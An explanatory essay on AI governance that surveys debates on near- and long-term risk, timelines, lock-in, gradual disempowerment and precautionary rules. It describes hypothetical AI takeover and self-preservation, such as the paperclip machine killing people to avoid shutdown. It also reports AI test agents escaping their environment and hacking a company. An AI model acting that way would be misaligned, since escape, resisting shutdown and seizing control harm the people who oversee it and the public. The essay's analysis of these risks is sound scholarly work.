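# Near-term and long-term governance of AI: preventing lasting harm, building good institutions, and choosing when to act

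## What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean in AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, norms, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from a school's rule on whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework to a treaty between states on autonomous weapons. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that the field deals with how people make decisions about AI and with the institutions that would help them decide well.

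People who work in AI governance often divide its problems into "near-term" and "long-term" ones. Near-term problems usually include biased hiring software, leaks of personal data and crashes of self-driving cars. Long-term problems usually include the loss of human control over machines far more intelligent than people. The terms seem to refer to dates, but writers have also used them for several other differences. By the end of 2026 the dates no longer matched those other differences. Mathematicians working with AI were proving famous theorems, which researchers had expected to happen around mid-century, while most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

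### Some working terms

Advanced AI here means AI capable enough to change whole societies, whether or not it exists yet. A program that could do most office work for less than a salary would qualify, but a spam filter would not. Other writers define it differently. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covered 101 definitions across 69 terms. Some definitions are based on the form of the machine, such as whether it reasons across many subjects as a person does. Others are based on the scientific route to building it, its effects on society, or a particular dangerous ability.

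The choice has legal consequences because a statute applies only to what its definitions cover. According to the review, US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, and officials had to update the number six times within a decade. A definition based on social effects avoids this problem, but a regulator cannot measure the effects of a system that nobody has used yet.

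An instrument is a specific tool of governance, such as a ban, a licence, a liability rule, a reporting duty or a fund. Preventive governance acts to avoid a bad outcome before it happens, as when a building code requires fire exits. Constructive governance builds an arrangement worth having, as when a town founds a public library. For AI, a compulsory safety test before a model's release would be preventive, and a public computing centre open to every university would be constructive. Both terms are plain descriptions with no established theory behind them, and a single law can be both preventive and constructive.

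### Presentists and futurists

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are linked to a dispute among AI researchers. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. Baum traced the futurists to the early days of the field, when the mathematician I.J. Good warned of machines that could improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. After early predictions of human-level machines failed, the field entered a lull known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. The dispute intensified again in the 2010s, when deep learning,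 the training of many-layered neural networks, was yielding useful products and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn wide attention to the dangers of machines more intelligent than people.

The two sides have different motivations. Some futurists see general intelligence as the grand aim of the science. Others argue from ethics that if all lives count equally, future lives count too. There may be far more future lives than present ones, so they think even a small chance that AI will change the course of civilisation matters more than most of what AI does this year. Baum noted the irony that the same principle of equality leads other people to fight racial bias in today's sentencing software.

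Presentists distrust speculation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng likened worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in 2016 that talk of an existential threat distracted from the discrimination that existing systems might already be making worse. Another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, saw no reason to attend to anything more than 25 years away. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that more distant events can still deserve attention. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the apparent divide between the two communities is a mistake because the issues connect at many points.

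### Four differences in one pair of words

For example, Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data indicating that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon. The two men disagreed about whether work on the risk was already important and feasible, and a dispute over arrival dates could not settle that.

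Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" to draw four different distinctions, all of them matters of degree. The first is capability, or whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impact, or whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. The third is certainty, or whether the problems are well understood or speculative. The fourth is extremity, or whether the work considers effects of every size or focuses on very large ones.

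A single author could change dimension halfway through a definition. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, defined near-term issues as those that society was grappling with already, which is a point about timing. He defined long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced, which is a point about what machines can do. The dimensions do tend to go together, since anyone who cares most about the largest effects must usually put up with more speculation. They can also separate, and for governance the most important separation is between how capable a system is and how long its effects last. Four invented but realistic cases show the combinations:

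| | Short-lived or repairable effect | Effect lasting decades or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's AI** | A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy, and the shop corrects it within days | Scoring software for loans and jobs widens the gap between social groups, and their children inherit the gap |
| **Much more advanced AI** | AI agents swamp a public office with applications until the office changes its procedure | A government uses AI surveillance and policing to make itself almost impossible to remove |

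The habit of sorting AI issues into near-term and long-term makes it easy to overlook the lasting effects of loan software. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data were affecting privacy norms. A family that cannot get a loan does not buy a house, so its children inherit less, and correcting the software later does not give them the house. This effect lasts decades, but some people who worry about the long term mean centuries or more, and the example may not show them that current algorithms have long-term effects in that sense.

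Dafoe's essay describes a broader way ordinary AI could cause lasting change. He compared AI to steam power and electricity, which had so many uses that they altered economies and armies without any single dramatic machine. On this view, even mundane AI could reduce labour's share of income, make repression easier and shift military power. The combustion engine, in his comparison, brought urban sprawl and climate change, and it is hard to blame either on one negligent person. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly examines how existing systems shift power among states, technology companies and the public. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) expected surveillance, job automation and military uses to become more disruptive as capabilities grew, and warned that early choices could produce lock-in, where an arrangement becomes very hard to change.

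Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme still combines when an issue arises with how long its consequences last, which governments need to consider separately. Early in their paper they list the two as separate sources of confusion, but they then put both into the single dimension of impact. Yet an effect may begin next month and last a century, or begin in thirty years and be over in a week.

### The case for a medium term

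In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) considers the medium term as possible common ground between the two ends of the scale. He lists six ways to define the periods: by calendar date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. He defines near-term AI by feasibility, as systems that already exist or have a clear path to deployment. He defines long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is anything between the two.

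Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that some intermediate period matters to both presentists and futurists. Presentists who worry about autonomous weapons have reason to care about the first ones that can tell soldiers from civilians. Futurists have reason to care about this period because engineers will design human-level AI in the years before it arrives, under institutions that may well outlive their founders. Baum also took seriously the possibility that the medium term might be a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. He found only partial support for his hypothesis across the areas he examined.

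Under his mixed definitions, "near-term AI" could still be in use well past Etzioni's 25-year horizon. For example, the US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, through the 2050s. This would happen if engineers fitted the bomber with the algorithms of 2020 and never updated them.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* makes a different argument for the middle and recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years. It says near-term work tends to react to problems. Algorithmic bias, for example, became a recognised problem only after well-publicised failures, such as racial bias in software that rated candidates for parole. Work on human-level AI, by contrast, relies on assumptions too broad to guide many decisions today. The essay links this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's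 effects are hard to predict while it is new and hard to change once it is established. Five to 15 years might be a "sweet spot", close enough to extrapolate from current research and early enough to act. The essay also calls for shared visions of the future people want, so its aims are constructive as well as preventive.

The reasoning is sound, but it relies on researchers being able to predict, at least roughly, what AI will do within a given number of years, and their record on that is poor.

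### Why calendar time no longer tracks capability

Baum (2016) described superintelligent computers as perhaps "decades or centuries away". At about that time, a forecast of advanced AI within 10 or 20 years was considered bold, and sceptics saw no sign of it within, say, 30. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, observed that the forecasts of industry leaders and traditional sceptics had since moved into a range of about three to 20 years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the earlier debate a perfectly sensible disagreement for its day. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with a long timeline. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which was 20 years away when he made the forecast, so even this sceptical date calls for attention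 under Etzioni's 25-year rule.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

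On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (Lean community blog, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. Because Alpöge took part in the work, the proof is not an exact match for the survey question, but that hardly explains an error of more than two decades.

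AI research itself has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. A single date for "human-level" AI would therefore be misleading even within one laboratory. The 2023 survey had already suggested this, since its respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but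 an even chance of being able to fill every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly seventy years, but suspected that the wording was partly responsible.

Abilities once considered "long-term" have thus arrived without many of the social effects that people put in the same category. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, found small and mixed effects on American jobs and small effects on productivity. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that data-centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised US output by about 0.6%, but he judged the productivity gains "debatable and not large". Small effects so far are weak evidence about later ones,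 because firms and public offices take time to reorganise around a new tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. A problem that lawmakers put off as long-term can therefore arrive before they have passed a law to deal with it.

The old distinction between near-term and long-term survives where it has a practical use. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, separates "proximate" risks, which come from systems already in use, from "structural" risks, which may grow as systems become more capable. It does so because the two kinds of risk place different demands on institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by urgency and by how widely the consequences spread. Urgency depends on how often harm occurs, how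 fast it can multiply and how little time remains to intervene. Fast-moving but local harms call for rapid response, while harms that build slowly across a society call for long monitoring.

Neither scheme directly accounts for whether anyone can undo the damage, so the following sections sort AI's impacts by size, duration and reversibility. An impact is limited if it is bounded in scale, soon visible and mostly repairable, and far-reaching if it is very large, lasts for generations or cannot be undone. These categories are separate from when an impact may begin, and today's systems can produce both kinds.

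## How does governing change when the effects are large, lasting and hard to undo?

Governments usually deal with limited harms after they happen. Suppose a clinic uses an AI model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug. The patient falls ill, a doctor traces the illness to the advice, a court makes the clinic pay damages, and the regulator tightens the rule on who must check such advice. The damages also give other clinics a reason to take care, since they can now estimate what a mistake would cost them.

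*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an example of such an estimate. If a model gives incorrect medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A clinic could compare that with the price of having a doctor check each answer. The error rate and claim cost here are illustrative. A real insurer would take them from past cases, so the method depends on harms that have already happened many times.

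Even limited impacts can include irreversible harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. But engineers can study the crash and legislators can change the rules so that other pedestrians are safer. This way of governing can work even when some harm is irreversible, as long as the people and institutions that make corrections survive it and have time to act.

Drawing on work by Margot Kaminski, Kasirzadeh describes four models of risk governance. The first, which US agencies relied on heavily from the 1960s to the 1980s, uses measurement and cost-benefit analysis, and works badly for risks nobody can quantify. The second, found in the National Environmental Policy Act, relies more on public participation and open decisions, and leaves room for precaution, or acting before the science is complete. Under the third, a central regulator scores activities as high, medium or low risk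 and sends inspectors accordingly. The draft of the EU's AI Act followed this model. Under the fourth, companies manage their own risks, partly to avoid liability. All four work best when regulators and companies can use past harms to decide where to look.

### What breaks the cycle of harm and correction

Five features of far-reaching impacts interfere with this cycle. One is that they can be irreversible for a whole society. If a government uses AI surveillance and policing to make itself almost impossible to remove, the voters and legislators who would have corrected the mistake no longer have the power to do so.

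Aviation regulators learned from many crashes, but some harms, such as human extinction, would leave no chance to learn and try again. There are also no past cases of extinction from which to calculate a probability like the 1% in the clinic example, and a regulator who waits for evidence of such a harm will be too late to prevent it.

Liability requires an identifiable defendant, which some harms lack. Thousands of firms might each lawfully replace some of their staff with AI and together leave wage earners with much less political influence, though no single firm would have caused that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control over AI as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work would have to be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are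 met. This is a form of societal adaptation, or reducing the harm done by a capability already in use.

Deep uncertainty makes even preparation hard. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that most present actions have large effects on the distant future, reports in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) that very few economists or risk analysts will make forecasts over centuries. When clients ask about very long-term risks, risk analysts increasingly list the possible dangers and plan for them without estimating how likely each is.

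Many of the people affected do not exist yet, so they cannot sue, vote or give evidence to a committee. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that the far future begins perhaps 100 years after a decision, when almost everyone living with the results would have been born after it. Today's officials would have to represent those people while guessing what they will want.

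A problem can have some of these features without the others. Climate change has many causes and burdens future people, but scientists understand it fairly well. An engineered pathogen could come from one laboratory, so a court might have someone to hold responsible even though the deaths could not be undone. Each feature stops a different part of ordinary governance from working, so far-reaching impacts do not all need the same special kind of governance.

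### Routes to lasting change

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone looked for effects of AI that many future generations would feel. They counted an effect if it changed the chance of a global catastrophe or of human extinction, if it locked in important aspects of the world for an extremely long time, or if it otherwise changed how good the world would be at every later point, as the end of all disease would. They found candidates in five areas:

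| Area | Possible lasting benefit | Possible lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Science** | New ways to store energy or slow ageing | Easier engineering of dangerous pathogens |
| **Cooperation and conflict** | Better ways for rivals to make binding commitments, for instance on disarmament | Automated military systems that escalate a conflict by mistake |
| **Power and inequality** | Economic growth that reduces poverty | A small group that gains control and uses AI surveillance to keep it |
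| **Knowledge and reasoning** | Earlier warning of epidemics and help with hard intellectual problems | Personalised persuasion that destroys trust in shared sources |
| **Values** | Less need to spend resources on arms races | AI systems with different goals taking control from people |

Clarke and Whittlestone had particular trouble finding research on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. They found a clearer mechanism by which AI could concentrate power and increase inequality. Companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, which win them a larger share of the market and let them acquire still more of all three. A competition authority may find it very difficult to remove an advantage that it could have removed in the early years.

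Their discussion of values also shows why one country's restraint may not last. Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms, and a social order dominated by the samurai lasted for more than 200 years. After 1853 Japan had to take up firearms again to resist Western colonisation, although this went against its elite's values. A country that forbids a military use of AI could face the same pressure from a rival.

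A very large effect can still leave the distant future much as it would have been. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would probably have done so soon afterwards. Some of AI's achievements in 2026 may be similar, since mathematicians might eventually have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. An invention or discovery that comes early has a lasting effect mainly when it changes a decision that people cannot reverse, such as when a vaccine arrives in time to stop a global pandemic.

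### Sudden catastrophe and accumulated damage

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause one. On the "decisive" hypothesis, it happens through an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them switching it off, and then use the Earth's resources, including their bodies, for paperclips. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so the machine could do this without malice.

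In another version of the story, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI system asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 without doing anything of the kind. This is weak evidence against the decisive hypothesis, which concerns much more capable systems that pursue a goal without limit and that nobody can stop.

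Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars that no international body is strong enough to stop.

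None of the earlier problems would have destroyed civilisation alone. Problems that people usually treat as part of the ethics of present-day AI, such as manipulation and loss of privacy, therefore help explain an existential catastrophe. This is Kasirzadeh's main reason for rejecting a sharp division between the two fields.

The scenario supports the hypothesis less well than it might, because Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the scenario's simultaneous attack on the electricity supply of three continents would be a disaster in almost any society. She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is Covid-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can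 travel, but the world recovered from it, so it does not show that a modern collapse would be permanent.

The two hypotheses call for different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to the system for limiting nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would have to recognise when the total damage was approaching a dangerous threshold. Kasirzadeh does not try to set that threshold and leaves methods for identifying it to later research, so for now regulators could collect the right reports and still not know when to act.

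### Losing influence while the economy grows

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any collapse or attack. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems cannot function without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies provide what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because they work.

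The second step is replacement. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the more complex work. AI could eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. A company that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to one that did not, and a state that insisted on them might fall behind its rivals. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as managers and officials kept making choices that looked sensible.

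Kulveit and colleagues compare institutions that no longer need people to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position, and if machines also did the work of its police and soldiers, it would not have to worry about people refusing orders.

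Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedy for trouble in one part of society, using another part to counter it, may only move the problem. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens then depend on the government for their living, but it no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

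At first the loss might only be relative. People could be richer than ever while a shrinking share of the economy responded to what they wanted. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities would become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The ordinary cycle of harm and correction would have particular difficulty with this kind of harm, because the usual measurements would look good. Output would rise and crime might fall. Kulveit and colleagues propose new measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of widely read or watched material that people create. Governments could start collecting these figures now, without waiting to find out whether the theory is right.

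The weakest claim in this account is that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its large oil revenues. This suggests that well-established institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, though Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques both this account and Kasirzadeh's, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while much work still required humans, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

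The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the second step. The small effects on American jobs so far suggest that AI has hardly begun to replace workers in the economy as a whole. The growth in data centres shows that investment is moving towards AI, but people still own those buildings and decide how to use them. Neither observation tests the claim that governments would neglect citizens they no longer needed, because no country has reached that point.

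### Why institutions might last longer than before

Rulers have often tried to make their arrangements permanent, and most have failed. They died, their successors wanted something else, and inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken all these causes of change.

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The feature may keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world,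 its government might change many times, but the future could still differ greatly from one in which the other country had won. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

The central mechanism is an institution run by AGI. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the AGI in charge of the army and the police. It would keep copies in several places in case an enemy destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that their goals still matched. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court question the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton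 about what they meant.

Other technologies could have a similar effect. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. They might also design the preferences of later generations, most of whom would probably be AI systems, so that nobody wanted to rebel. A world government would also face no foreign competitors.

MacAskill argues that the decisive moment could come before most of these technologies exist. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, a temporary measure, such as giving one office control of all military AI during an emergency, deserves as much scrutiny as a permanent one.

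The argument for lock-in requires that a dominant power emerge, that it want permanence, and that its engineers be able to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. Clarke and Whittlestone wrote in 2022 that nobody yet had a reliable way to do the last of these. An AGI that misinterpreted its constitution might preserve something its makers never wanted, which would be another kind of lock-in. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, written by a proponent of the argument, describes its author's earlier discussion of societies that remain stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made the argument in much more detail, but no one can test it against a society that has such technology.

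MacAskill thought AGI was likely to arrive this century, and in August 2025 he cited a forecast of a 77% chance by 2045. The AI results of 2026 make early dates easier to believe, but they aren't evidence about whether anyone could then keep the same institutions in place for centuries.

### The objection that effects fade

Thorstad most directly challenges the idea that present decisions shape the distant future. Its supporters claim that in many decisions, the best option has expected long-term benefits greater than the expected short-term effects of any other option. He thinks this is true of far fewer decisions than they suppose, for three reasons.

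Thorstad first argues that large long-term effects are often extremely improbable. Suppose an action's long-term effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of saving more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of an enormous benefit is too small to matter. As evidence that effects fade, Thorstad cites studies of wartime bombing in Japan and Vietnam, which found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

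The second reason is that possible good and bad effects cancel out when nobody can tell which are more likely. The Roman sacking of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but historians would still struggle to say whether for better or worse. The third reason is that people can choose only among the options they know about. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness would improve the whole future of the world, but a donor with $5,000 has no way to find them.

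Thorstad accepts some exceptions, such as the US-funded Space Guard Survey, which from the 1990s mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. It qualifies because extinction would be permanent, astronomers can predict the paths of asteroids very well, and Congress knew what it could fund.

AI governance falls between the asteroid survey and the treatment of blindness. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship would last regardless of its cause, so the first reason has less force here. But nobody can calculate the path of AI as astronomers calculate an orbit, so the second reason applies strongly. The large error in AI researchers' 2023 forecast about famous mathematical problems supports Thorstad's doubts about forecasting. It also means that experts' belief that a danger is far away is not a good reason to feel safe.

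MacAskill replies that the future may be less changeable than the past, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The analogy explains how history could settle but gives no evidence that it will. A better reply is that the bombing studies may be testing the wrong kind of effect, because the survivors kept their skills and customs and the rest of the country could help them rebuild. Thorstad lists possible exceptions, including changes in social trust after the African slave trade and in family norms after the introduction of the plough, but he warns that these findings are few and disputed. Still, any lasting effects of AI are more likely to come from changes in power and customs than from damaged buildings.

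The objection also matters less to a government than to a philosopher concerned with millions of years. A regime that used AI to stay in power for 60 years might leave no trace after a thousand, but it would have ruled most of its citizens for their entire adult lives. Governments can have good reason to prevent that without any view about the very distant future. They can also choose measures that don't depend on long-term forecasts, such as keeping elections and courts able to reverse a decision. These measures have option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

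### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs exceptional governance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously while people remained in control of both technologies. They describe AI as a tool, predict that it will stay one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that governments treat it as one.

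Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages of progress. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then develop products from it. People and organisations then have to decide to use those products and change how they work, and the technology spreads slowly through the economy. Each stage can only go so fast, so a better model does not immediately change society. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adjust.

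They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent machines will be hard to control. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, such measures would make things much worse, because AI's real dangers would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They present this as the median outcome they expect and admit they cannot be certain of it.

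The economy in 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. AI has produced mathematical results while most firms use it only lightly, which is the gap they describe between invention and adoption. Their prediction covers decades, though, and less than two years have passed, so it is too soon to confirm it. AI companies have also adopted their own tools much faster than other firms have, as OpenAI has with its research agents. If those agents speed up the invention of better systems, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold that work back.

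Some of the dangers described above could also arise if adoption is slow. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment that requires no sudden jump in what AI can do, so they could accept that the change will take decades and still expect people to lose their influence by the end. Slow adoption would weaken MacAskill's case more, since much of it relies on AI causing an explosion of new technology within years or decades. A median forecast also gives governments little guidance about disasters that are unlikely but still worth preparing for, as house fires are.

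The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than the two pictures of AI suggest. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help with any harm that leaves people able to respond. Backup power and stronger cyber defences, for instance, would make the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario less dangerous whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Resilience helps much less once the harm has reached the institutions that would organise the recovery, so the case for acting beforehand is strongest for harms of that kind.

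## How does preventive governance of advanced AI work?

Preventing far-reaching harm means giving something up before anyone can show that the harm would have happened. A government needs a rule for how much to give up, and an instrument that stops the dangerous activity and little else. Both needs became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the reaction at the United Nations that September. The Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing" of AI, several presidents wanted stronger controls, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

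### Bostrom's rule

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok". Under this rule, a policy that made the world much richer but slightly raised the chance of extinction would be bad.

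The rule rests on how many people might live in the future. Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each person lives 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ lives on average, which is a hundred times as many as would be saved by rescuing a million people today.

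Thorstad disputed this reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, compared with Bostrom's ten million. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the figure to 4.5, and removing it raises the figure to five. Bostrom's number therefore requires the risk to fall to a very low level later and stay there. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that this could happen if humanity got through its present dangers, but nobody has shown that it will. Governments don't need to settle the question, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to act.

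Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and accepted that people have other moral aims. His definition of existential catastrophe also includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops the technology that a really good future would need. An irreversible ban on advanced AI might cause such stagnation, so maxipok supports a long delay much more strongly than a permanent ban.

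### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Anyone who wants to maximise a probability needs some idea of which policies raise it. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is for cases where scientists lack even that knowledge. It has a strict form, a cost-benefit form and a form for catastrophic harm.

In its strict form, the precautionary principle requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Some versions also reverse the burden of proof, so that a company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict principle gives no guidance, because both banning a technology and allowing it can create risks, so the principle, taken literally, forbids both. A country that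 bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which produces deadly smoke. A regulator who forbids AI diagnosis because the software might miss a cancer also has to consider the cancers that doctors miss without it.

The cost-benefit form of the precautionary principle avoids this problem. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Commission added in 2000 that regulators should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review their measures as the science improves. This works well when estimates are rough but still informative. But informed people's estimates of the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI range from almost zero to almost certain, so the result depends mostly on whose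 estimate the regulator uses.

Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators could then choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad, a method called maximin. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), explained when maximin is reasonable. There must be no reliable probabilities, the other options must risk outcomes that people could not accept, and people must care relatively little about the extra gains they would miss by playing safe. The feared outcome must also be realistic, or any imaginary disaster would justify a ban.

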